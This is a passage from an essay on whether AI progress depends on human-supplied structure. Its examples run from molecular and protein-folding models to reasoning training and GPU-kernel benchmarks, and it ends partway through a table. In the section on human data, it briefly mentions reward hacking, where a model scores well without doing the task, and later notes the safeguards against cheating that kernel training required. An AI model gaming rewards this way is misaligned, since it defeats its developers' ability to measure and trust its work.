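The second comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The networks trained only on rotated copies got worse as they grew, which suggests a problem in their training, and Kreiman and colleagues reached an error of 18 with a much larger transformer using rotated copies. The comparisons also use equal numbers of training molecules but ignore the extra computation each molecule requires. This may partly explain why Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who counted the extra computation, found no gain from the penalty they tried.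 But their penalty acted on the final predictions rather than the internal description, and they say a different penalty might scale differently.

In longer runs, the best TransIP model came close to the small eSEN on forces (14.7 against 13.0) and beat it on energy, while processing atoms about 70% faster. A larger eSEN was still far ahead on forces, at 6.8. For these runs, however, Elhag and colleagues added hand-made features that describe the distances between atoms. Distances do not change under rotation, so these inputs restored some of the symmetry that the researchers had removed from the architecture. Even without those features, people had chosen rotation as the thing for the network to learn, as they had in the soft preference for symmetry that Wilson describes.

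### Does accurate prediction mean that a model has learned the structure?

So far the measure of success has been prediction error, but a network can predict very well without learning the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation on new solar systems.

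They then trained the network a little more to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is easy to calculate from the masses and the distance, because it is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best fit its predictions returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

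Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. Networks trained on game records nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The original training had rewarded predicting the next move, and the network had kept about as much information about the position as that task required.

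This is the best evidence in the section for the second premise of the argument for a human limit, that data alone does not provide enough structure, but it is weaker than it first appears. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices unrelated to gravity. The original team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It only partly succeeded. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurred cloud of points, and without reliable distances it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance.

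Liu and colleagues fed the network plain coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and shortened the stretch of past positions it could use. With a long stretch, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. It could not do that with a short stretch, and instead formed an internal representation of Newtonian force.

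None of these changes is specific to gravity, and all of them would suit many other physical systems, so the missing structure was broad. But the people who made the changes already knew what the right answer looked like. They could tell that the first network had failed by comparing it with Newton's law. If the law had been unknown, accurate predictions might have satisfied everybody.

Whether the failure matters depends on the use. Kepler's approach is enough for predicting orbits, but an engineer who wants to apply a network to a new kind of problem needs it to have learned something more general. The molecular transformer had an easier task than the planetary one because its training labels included the forces themselves. It also passed a test of wider use, in which Kreiman and colleagues used it to simulate ten molecules. The distances between atoms were closer to those from a larger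 reference model than were the distances produced by two versions of the small eSEN. Ten molecules is a small sample, though, and the reference was another learned model.

### Language models and specialised models

Language models are more general still, because people can describe a molecule, a table or a road network to them in words. Rezaee's review describes researchers in several fields who tried language models and then put specialised parts back, and it also explains why good scores can mislead. In one experiment that Rezaee cites, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The resulting systems were far smaller and did as well or better, so the forecasts had not depended on the language model. In another, researchers changed only how the text described a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and accuracy moved by between 5 and 62 percentage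 points, depending on the task. If a system had learned the graph's structure, its accuracy should not depend on the wording.

Rezaee does find successes, mainly where there are only a handful of training examples or where the data already contain a lot of text. Overall, he concludes that specialisation has moved to other parts of the system rather than disappeared. One person chose the papers, and agreement with a second rater who checked the selection rule was only moderate. His conclusion covers only models that work through language, so it does not settle whether a transformer that reads coordinates directly can replace eSEN.

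### What remains open in atomistic modelling

In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) call the choice between built-in and learned equivariance an ongoing debate, and they list whether physical structure still helps at extreme scale among the open questions. They can point to evidence on both sides. A compact equivariant network with about 700,000 parameters rivals much larger systems on a materials-discovery benchmark, but the gains from equivariance often vanish when researchers account for the extra parameters it adds. Work on both designs has continued. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* appeared in July 2026 and *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* in October 2026.

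Designers also build in structure other than rotation, some of which may matter more or even do harm. Conservation of energy is one example. A network that predicts forces directly can produce forces that no energy function could generate, and a simulated molecule may then slowly gain or lose energy until the simulation is useless. Calculating the forces from the predicted energy prevents this. Kreiman and colleagues switched their transformer to that method after its main training, and it then conserved energy in simulations of five molecules, although the extra training was less stable.

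Another built-in assumption is locality, which means that only nearby atoms affect each other. This approximation reduces the computation needed for message passing. Creed and colleagues describe models with short-range interactions that predicted a liquid accurately but failed on small clusters and vapour, where distant atoms matter more. More data cannot fix this if the network has no way to pass information far enough. In this case the built-in structure limits the model, and a transformer has the advantage because it starts without that assumption.

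Whether human pace limits AI progress depends more on the kind of structure models need than on whether built-in structure keeps helping as they grow. Rotational symmetry is the same for every molecule. People worked out the mathematics long ago, and a free software library called e3nn now provides the operations for building equivariant networks. Even if eSEN and its successors stay ahead at every scale, people don't have to supply this structure again for each new molecule.

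## When structure leaves the architecture, do people still supply it?

Designers can remove structure from a network's architecture while keeping it in the network's training. Protein folding is a good example, because since 2021 several teams have replaced parts of one highly specialised design with general-purpose components.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Most of those structures are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. A program that learns to predict shape from sequence therefore has few examples to train on.

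### AlphaFold 2 and its built-in knowledge

AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system, made up for the shortage with knowledge about proteins. Its designers built in four main ideas.

- Aligned sequences. The system looks up the protein's evolutionary relatives and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so correlated changes hint at contact.
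- Pair representation. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, however far apart they are in the chain.
- Triangle updates. Distances among three points must be consistent, since no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. The network therefore updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides.
- Equivariant geometry. The network tracks a position and orientation for each amino acid, with rotational symmetry built in.

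At CASP14, a blind prediction contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues credit the built-in physics and geometry with letting the network learn far more efficiently from limited data.

AlphaFold 2's developers also used the network to make more training data. A first version predicted structures for about 356,000 protein sequences, and they kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new copy from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions, which improved accuracy considerably. Both networks had the same architecture, but later teams used AlphaFold 2's predictions to train networks with much less domain knowledge built in.

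### AlphaFold 3 drops some of it

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, wanted one system for proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. AlphaFold 2's geometry was designed around amino acids, which made it awkward for this purpose, and removing most of it had reduced accuracy only modestly. They replaced it with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions, removes the noise step by step and has no built-in rotational symmetry. They also cut the processing of aligned sequences to four blocks but kept the pair table and its 48 processing blocks almost unchanged.

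The new system was more accurate on proteins than its predecessor, but its diffusion model invented plausible compact structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier and more specialised system, usually drew these stretches as long loose loops. Abramson and colleagues added AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the more general system's training data, and the invented structures became much rarer.

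ByteDance's *SeedFold* (2025) applies the same remedy on a far larger scale. Its designers reasoned that AlphaFold 3's transformer lacks AlphaFold 2's biases and so may generalise poorly from limited data. They added 26.4 million structures predicted with AlphaFold 2 to 180,540 experimental ones, making the training set 147 times larger. SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks. But it still uses triangle updates, and half of the examples it sees in training are experimental.

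### SimpleFold

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went much further. Their model, developed at Apple, has no aligned sequences, pair table, triangle updates or equivariant layers. It consists of standard transformer blocks and learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In training, a computer mixes the true atom positions x with random noise ε:

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε,

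where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network sees the mixture and the amino acid sequence, and learns to predict x − ε, the direction in which the atoms should move. To fold a new protein, it starts from noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. Wang and colleagues trained it on randomly rotated structures.

They tested it on the 183 proteins in CAMEO22 and on 70 harder ones from CASP14. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. TM-score measures overall shape, and LDDT measures the distances between nearby atoms. ESMFold, the third system, uses a protein language model instead of aligned sequences but keeps a pair table.

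| Model | CAMEO22 TM-score | CAMEO22 LDDT | CASP14 TM-score | CASP14 LDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.778 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.792 | 0.701 | 0.637 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.720 | 0.666 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.611 | 0.537 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's TM-score on the easier set and 85% on the harder set, where it scores slightly higher than ESMFold. AlphaFold 2 also receives aligned sequences, so we can't tell from its lead on the harder set how much its specialised architecture contributes.

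Scale helped unevenly. The model with 3 billion parameters had nearly twice as many parameters as the next largest and was trained on about four times as many structures. TM-score on CAMEO22 rose only from 0.835 to 0.837, and LDDT fell slightly. The gain on CASP14 was a little larger.

### What SimpleFold inherits

SimpleFold's blocks are general, but much of the knowledge that its designers removed from the architecture reaches it by other routes.

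- Predicted structures. Almost 9 million of its training examples are predictions by earlier folding models, which Wang and colleagues filtered using the confidence scores attached to them.
- A protein language model. ESM2, with 3 billion parameters, converts the amino acid sequence into numbers before SimpleFold sees it. Its parameters stay frozen throughout.
- A domain-specific loss term. Besides the flow-matching error, training penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms. Late in training this penalty gets up to five times its original weight.
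- The Protein Data Bank. About 160,000 experimental structures come from it, and the models that made the predictions also learned from it.

Some domain knowledge even remains in the architecture. The network groups atoms by amino acid, lets each atom attend only to atoms of nearby amino acids in its outer layers, and uses reference shapes from a rule-based chemistry program.

These items involve very different amounts of human knowledge. ESM2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids in sequences, so nobody had to tell it how proteins fold. The experimental structures took decades of laboratory work. The predicted structures are the hardest to classify, because a computer produced them, but it used a network whose design includes many human ideas about proteins.

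Wang and colleagues trained a version with 700 million parameters on four datasets, ranging from experimental structures alone to the full collection. Accuracy tended to improve as they added predicted structures. This shows that the predictions helped, but not whether they helped because of AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry. Testing that would require millions of experimental structures for comparison, which do not exist.

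In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub advanced the general approach with ESMFold2, whose language model, according to Biohub (2026), learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The introduction to Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast episode with Biohub's head of science, presents the system as an example of the bitter lesson in biology. But according to a footnote, the training data include AlphaFold 2's predictions, so the system depends indirectly on aligned sequences.

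The system also depends directly on aligned sequences for its best results. *Biological Molecules as Language* reports an LDDT of 0.85 from the sequence alone and 0.89 with aligned sequences, which equals AlphaFold 3. The system's first stage is a plain transformer, followed by a pairmixer, a network that keeps a table of pairs. The pairmixer design comes from *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) and retains one of AlphaFold 2's two kinds of triangle update. Five years after AlphaFold 2, one of the most successful systems built on general sequence learning still used part of AlphaFold 2's specialised geometry.

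### How distillation passes on structure

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) tested whether it also passes on the teacher's built-in biases (*Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*). They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on centred images of handwritten digits, then tested both on shifted digits. The convolutional network got 98.1% right and the fully connected one 37.3%.

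They then trained the plain network on the convolutional network's outputs for the same centred images, and its accuracy on shifted digits rose to 51.0%. It reached only 39.5% when its teacher was another plain network, so most of the gain came from the teacher's design. On resized digits, distillation from the convolutional network raised the plain network's accuracy from 79.4% to 90.4%, not far below the convolutional network's 96.2%.

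The student was not trained on any shifted or resized digits. The teacher gave it a probability for every possible answer, which could show, for example, that a certain 4 looks a little like a 9. These probabilities reflect which images the teacher treats as similar, and that depends partly on the teacher's architecture. But the student closed less than a quarter of the gap on shifted digits.

Protein models mostly use a second route, in which a student model trains on structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted for millions of proteins no laboratory has examined. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates push it towards shapes with consistent distances, so almost all of the student's training examples have them. The student can therefore learn from examples the consistency that AlphaFold 2's designers had to build in.

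The teacher's mistakes can pass to the student in the same way. Filtering by confidence removes many of them, but it also skews the data towards proteins that are easy for the teacher to predict. Biohub's model card for ESMFold2 warns that some protein families are over-represented in the model's training data and that performance may vary on others.

### The same inventory for atoms

Kreiman and colleagues trained a molecular transformer with no built-in physics, but it still learns from human theory because its labels come from density functional theory.

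Its training molecules come from a much larger collection, described in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025). The collection contains more than 140 million calculations on about 83 million molecular systems, covers 83 elements, and took billions of processor-core hours to produce. A companion dataset for materials, OMat24, contains about 118 million calculations.

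People not only supplied the theory but also chose which version of it to use. That choice matters because earlier datasets used different versions, which made it hard to train a single model on all of them, according to *UMA* (2025). People also decided which molecules and arrangements of atoms to include. *Zatom-2* (2026) reports that one part of OMol25 covers roughly 300,000 families of molecules, with calculations for about 30% of the available shapes in each. But machine-learned models already do some of this work. For metal complexes, they simulated how the atoms move, and the dataset's builders randomly picked five moments from each simulation for the full calculation.

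Density functional theory runs as a program, so labelling another molecule takes computing time but almost no human thought. But a network that learns only from these labels will tend to reproduce the theory's errors, which limits its accuracy. Correcting those errors requires a better theory, more exact calculations or experiments.

### What language models still get from people

Language models get even more from existing human work than protein models do, because people wrote most of the text they first train on. AI companies can reuse that text for every new model, but they keep paying for new human work for later training, mainly expert-written examples, grading rubrics and training environments.

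Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training material. In October 2025, the company reported having more than 30,000 contractors and paying them over $85 an hour on average, or more than $1.5 million a day in total. That is about $550 million a year through one supplier. But it averages only about $50 per contractor per day, or roughly 35 minutes of work, so most of these experts probably contributed only occasionally.

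A rubric lists the points a good answer should contain, so graders can use it to score answers that have no single correct form. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics for training, with a language model checking each answer against the criteria to produce the reward. On HealthBench questions, this gave scores up to about 30% higher than training on a single overall mark from a language model. Language models also wrote the training rubrics, working from reference answers.

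The newest of these markets is for environments. An environment might be a copy of an online shop with a shopping list and a program that checks the basket. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed people in the business for an article published in January 2026 and found that tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

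Spending on this scale is evidence that the companies expect the material to improve their models. It is weaker evidence that they need it, because competing companies will also pay for material that is helpful but not essential.

### Learning with few human examples

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested how far a model could get without worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a model that had only been through its first stage of training and gave it problems with checkable answers. A simple program rewarded correct answers and the right format. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared them with one another:

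A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i says how strongly to reinforce it. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Correct attempts get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to reason.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples that people had helped to write and check, a large amount of model-written data, and rewards for answers that people prefer. The AIME score barely changed, at 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. The additions therefore helped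 far more when answers were judged by preference than when a program could check them, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of human work from that of the other additions.

R1-Zero still needed problems from people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed those too. One model both invents and solves small programming puzzles: predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. As a puzzle-maker, the model earns

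1 − (average success rate),

or nothing if it never solves the puzzle. It therefore does best by inventing puzzles that it can solve only occasionally.

A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.2 percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. It also did slightly better overall than similar models trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. But people had designed the three types of puzzle and the interpreter, and the model had already learned from human text and code.

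Automatic methods can also produce larger environments. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used programs and language models to add bugs to 128 existing software projects so that the projects' own tests failed. This produced 50,000 repair tasks for a few cents each. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on successful repairs by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Human programmers had written the projects and their tests. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3.2 on more than 1,800 automatically built environments with 85,000 prompts.

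### Is human data a crutch?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that AI will need human data only temporarily. They say that developers have already used most of the best human data, and that a system that imitates people cannot discover what people do not yet know. They expect future systems to learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results such as a user's heart rate or an exam mark. Their example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by trial and error.

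Sutton was harsher about language models in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He objected that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that would make one action better than another. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His objection applies best to the first stage of training. R1-Zero improved through training toward a goal, the correct answer. But it started from a model that had learned by imitation, so its improvement does not show that experience alone would have been enough.

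The usual reply is that somebody has to design the experience. Go's rules already define the game and its winner, but someone has to build a simulator and a way to keep score for a task such as running a company's accounts. The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025) that this work now needs skilled specialists instead of cheap labelling. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Epoch AI's interviewees also described quality as a serious problem, especially reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Silver and Sutton accept part of the reply. They suggest that users could set goals and give occasional feedback, and that a little human data could then support a lot of learning.

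### Inheritance or continuing need?

Both sides can point to human input in every system described here. To see whether it limits the pace of progress, suppose that solving n new problems takes

F + v × n

hours of human work. F is what people must supply once, and v is what each further problem requires. A large F may delay the first success by decades, as it did in protein folding, but it does not slow what follows. Only v can hold progress to a human pace.

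For an ordinary protein, v is now close to zero, because nobody has to determine another structure or invent another kind of triangle update before ESMFold2 can make a prediction. The same is true of new molecules of a familiar kind. F still matters in fields where people have not yet done the initial work, such as areas of engineering with few public designs, because a network that designs pumps cannot reuse what AlphaFold 2 learned about proteins.

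In language models, v differs greatly between subjects. It is very low for coding puzzles, which programs can generate and check almost without limit. It is higher in medicine or law, where experts have to decide what counts as a good answer, although model-written rubrics are reducing it. Tasks also stop being useful for training as a model improves. In DeepSeek's method, if all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A better model therefore needs harder problems, and people must supply them unless a machine can produce them with reliable answers.

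Checking a model's output can keep v above zero even when the model needs no further instruction. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that would attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. The search took days instead of months or years, and between 36% and 88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target. Researchers had to make and test the proteins in a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

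## What changes when each test takes hours or weeks?

Making and testing a protein in a laboratory takes far longer than scoring a game of Go. In June 2026, Rozanov and colleagues hypothesized that as feedback time (the time between proposing a solution and learning whether it works) grows, it sets "a fundamental limit to purely data-driven methods". They add that if they are right, people may have a bigger role in the future of AI.

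They contrast the almost instant scoring in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof with much slower tests in other fields. They estimate that a test takes 2 to 30 minutes for a GPU kernel, an hour to several weeks for a chemical synthesis, and less than a day to several months for a new way of training a language model. The table gives their figures for running tests one after another.

| Time per test | A thousand tests | A million tests |
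|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,165 years |

The mathematics model that trained on 817 examples would have needed 34 days of testing if each example took an hour to check. It went through the examples 15 times, but training can reuse a checked solution without another test. Rozanov and colleagues, who doubt that learning from less data would solve the problem of slow tests, assume an hour of checking for each of the more than 12,000 training steps. Their total comes to over a year because it counts every example 15 times.

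### The number of tests and the chance of success

Rozanov and colleagues also express the problem as a formula. Suppose a team can run k tests at a time, each test takes a time τ, and the team has a total time B. It can then complete

M = kB / τ

tests. Let p be the chance that any one candidate is good enough. Each candidate fails with probability 1 − p, so if the candidates are independent, all M of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M. The chance of at least one success is

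P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

Take a chemistry team that runs ten one-day tests in parallel for a year. It completes 10 × 365 = 3,650 tests. If one candidate in 10,000 works, the team's chance of success is

1 − 0.9999^3,650 ≈ 31%.

If knowledge of the field narrows the search so that one candidate in 1,000 works, the chance rises to about 97%. But the team could also reach 97% without that knowledge by running 100 tests at a time instead of ten.

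The two remedies work equally well because, when p is small, P is very close to 1 − e^(−pM), and pM equals pkB/τ. Multiplying p by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying k or B by ten, or dividing τ by ten. Slow tests make good guesses more valuable, but the guesses need not come from people, since a better-trained model also raises p. Human knowledge can even lower p to zero if it rules out every candidate that would have worked.

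The formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt and every problem, which can make extra tests look more useful than they are. In *AdaExplore* (2026), Du, Zhuo and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write GPU kernels for tasks from *KernelBench* (2025), a standard test of this skill. A single attempt was correct 22% of the time. If every task had that chance, 25 attempts would produce a correct kernel for 99.8% of tasks. The actual figure was 76%, because some tasks were much harder than others. Extra tests help little on problems where p is almost zero, and those are the problems where a new idea is most valuable.

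In practice, later attempts also depend on earlier ones. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) describes a system that records its failures, partial successes and working code so that later attempts can start from them. With good records, p rises as the tests go on.

### Running many tests at once

The 114-year figure leaves out parallel testing, although the formula includes it. AI's best-known successes depended on parallel testing. AlphaZero's nine hours of training games, for example, would have taken about five years on a single chip.

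Biology provides a more extreme case. In *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, Tsuboyama, Dauparas and colleagues (2023) measured how firmly small proteins hold their folded shape. They made up to 900,000 different proteins in one batch, each attached to a strand of DNA that identified it. They added an enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins faster than folded ones, pulled out the proteins that were still whole, and read the attached DNA to identify them. The experiment took one week, whereas 900,000 one-week tests run one after another would take about 17,000 years. The reagents cost about $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per protein, not counting the cost of making and reading the DNA.

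Few tests are this easy to combine. The method suits small proteins, and the final dataset covers only those with 40 to 72 amino acids. Some proteins unfolded completely or were too stable to measure, and the team kept about 776,000 of 1.8 million measurements as reliable. Protein designers also need to know about more than stability.

Parallel testing has another drawback, which the formula leaves out. A team that runs all its tests at once has to choose every candidate before it sees any results. If each test takes a week, the team gets only 52 rounds of learning a year, however large k is. In experiments by Du and colleagues, parallel testing gave most, but not all, of the benefit of sequential testing. When GPT-5-mini wrote 50 separate kernels for each task and the researchers kept the best, 87% of the medium-difficulty tasks had a correct kernel, and the average speed-up was 1.69 times.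 When it wrote 50 kernels in sequence, using the test results each time, every task had a correct kernel and the average speed-up was 1.96 times.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, depends even more on rounds, because each update uses results from the latest version of the model. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a kernel-writing model for about 150 updates. If each attempt needed only one test and all the attempts for an update ran in parallel, 150 updates would take 150 days with one-day tests and almost three years with one-week tests. The real wait would be longer, because their model could revise each kernel over up to 200 turns.

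Running tests in parallel does not make them cheaper, either. A company can grow thousands of plants side by side, but it can't build thousands of full-size aircraft prototypes, and it may have the computing power for only one full-scale training run of a language model at a time. The hypothesis is most convincing for tests like the last two, which are both slow and expensive.

### The GPU-kernel experiment

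Rozanov and colleagues tested their idea on the 100 Level 1 tasks in KernelBench, which are its easiest. For each task, a model receives a working operation in PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, and must write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. In the plain method, iterative refinement, the model revises its kernel using test feedback. In the staged method, a program finds the first of the five ordered checks that the kernel fails, and the model also gets a prompt written for that check.

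The table shows the share of tasks with a correct kernel.

| Model | Plain refinement | With staged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| Devstral 2 | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B, extra training on code | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 2% |

The prompts clearly helped most models, which supports the case for adding structure. They did much less for speed, which is the purpose of writing a kernel. The share of gpt-oss-120b's kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch rose from 4% to 11%, but results varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

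The two versions of Qwen3-30B support the other side, because extra training on code helped more than the prompts did. A DeepSeek coding model also gained little, going from 18% to 20%, but it is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1, so only the Qwen models can be compared fairly.

Neither result tests the hypothesis, because Rozanov and colleagues never varied the feedback time. Staged prompts might help just as much if each test took a millisecond. A proper experiment would run the same models on the same tasks with limits of, say, 5, 50 and 500 tests, and check whether the prompts help more when fewer tests are allowed. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical account of the limits on discovery by AI, does not settle the question either, because it does not fully capture delays in verification.

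Du and colleagues come closer to testing the hypothesis by giving models written rules for avoiding common errors. On medium-difficulty tasks, the rules raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 32 percentage points with one attempt and by 24 with 25 attempts. The hypothesis predicts this larger gain when attempts are few. But for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker model, the gain was 10 points with one attempt and 30 with 25, so the pattern does not always hold.

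### Are the expert prompts inductive biases?

Rozanov and colleagues define an inductive bias as a constraint on the space of solutions, but their prompts hardly fit that definition. The prompt for a kernel that crashes includes the error message, a statement that the model's answer compiled but had runtime errors, and an instruction to think carefully. It contains no knowledge of graphics chips and rules out no kernels. The prompts hardly fit the usual, broader definition either, since they are mainly instructions about what to fix first.

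The order of the checks contains more human knowledge, but any programmer would recognise it, and it applies to almost any compiled program. The experiment therefore shows that a little general advice can help a weak model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI needs deep expertise.

The staged method's quick checks could still become very useful when full tests are slow. Suppose a quick check takes a minute, the full test takes a day, and 90% of candidates fail the quick check. Only one candidate in ten then needs the full test, so the team can screen almost ten times as many candidates in the same time. Rozanov and colleagues mention that splitting a task shortens the feedback time at each stage, but they do not measure the saving.

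### Learning from tests instead of experts

Other kernel work in 2026 got much higher scores by letting models learn from test results. *LEAP* (Li, Chen and Tang, 2026) first trained a model on examples of PyTorch code rewritten in CUDA, then used reinforcement learning. The model writes eight kernels for each task and debugs them only if the results are mixed. Further attempts would teach it little on an easy task, where nearly all the kernels pass, and would probably be wasted on one where nearly all fail.

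The reward also adapts to the difficulty of the task. In the version with two tries, a kernel that passes on the second try earns

(N₃ − N₁) / (G − 1),

where N₁ is the number of kernels that passed on the first try, N₃ is the number that failed both times and G is the total. Suppose that one of eight kernels passes at once, two pass on the second try and five fail. The second-try kernels each earn (5 − 1)/7 = 0.57. If five pass at once and one fails, they each lose 0.57. Fixing a mistake thus earns a reward on a hard task and a penalty on an easy one, and nobody has to set the amounts by hand.

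LEAP reached a given accuracy in about half the time competing methods needed. The trained model got 84% of Level 1 tasks right on the first try and 95% within three tries, compared with 80% and 91% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update used 256 kernels and took about 700 seconds, or less than three seconds per kernel. At that rate a million kernels would take about a month, whereas testing them one after another would take 4 to 57 years at the estimated 2 to 30 minutes per test. Kernel programming is therefore a poor example of a field with slow feedback.

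Dai and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 tasks, most of which a language model had made by combining standard operations. Their model's Level 1 score rose from 90% to 100%. People still wrote the model's reward, its safeguards against cheating and its instructions for optimising a kernel.

These results use the same 100 tasks as the staged-prompt experiment, so they show what models can do without an expert guiding them through each stage. They don't show how much better reinforcement learning is than prompting, because the starting models, the number of tries and the rules all differed. LEAP, for instance, barred kernels from calling ready-made library code. The newest general models hardly need either kind of help to write correct kernels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, gave GPT-5.5 a standard prompt and five separate attempts at each task. It solved 99%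 of Level 1, but its kernels were about 10% slower than PyTorch on average.

AdaExplore gives the model written rules instead of training it. It makes up 200 practice tasks, has the model attempt them, and uses a language model to turn each error into a short rule. One such rule is that a kernel in Triton, a Python-like language for graphics chips, cannot contain a "break" statement. AdaExplore keeps the 78 rules that came up at least three times. Adding these rules to GPT-5-mini's prompt raised its success rate on a single attempt from 22% to 54%. An equally long summary of Triton's functions, taken from the software itself, raised it only to 34%. These figures are not comparable with the Level 1 results, because Du and colleagues used harder tasks and a different language.

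These rules fully count as domain structure, and a machine produced them. But they help some models much more than others. Rules written by GPT-5-mini raised the larger GPT-5 from 51% to 65%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 33% to 34%. AdaExplore also needed about 5,000 attempts to collect the rules, with 25 steps on each of 200 tasks. If each attempt took a day and ten could run at once, that would take 500 days, while an expert who already knew the rules could write them down in an afternoon.

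### Does detailed expert advice still help?

In *D2K-Bench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of real expertise. They took 26 expert-written kernels, many for software that runs language models, and explained the ideas behind each one without showing the code. In one task, the obvious method updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times. The expert's method does most of the work on smaller square matrices and updates the large one only twice.

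Five models attempted every task with and without the advice, with up to 350 turns per attempt. A score of 2 means the code runs twice as fast as the first correct kernel from another model, Anthropic's Fable 5. The experts' own code scores 2.33.

| Model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
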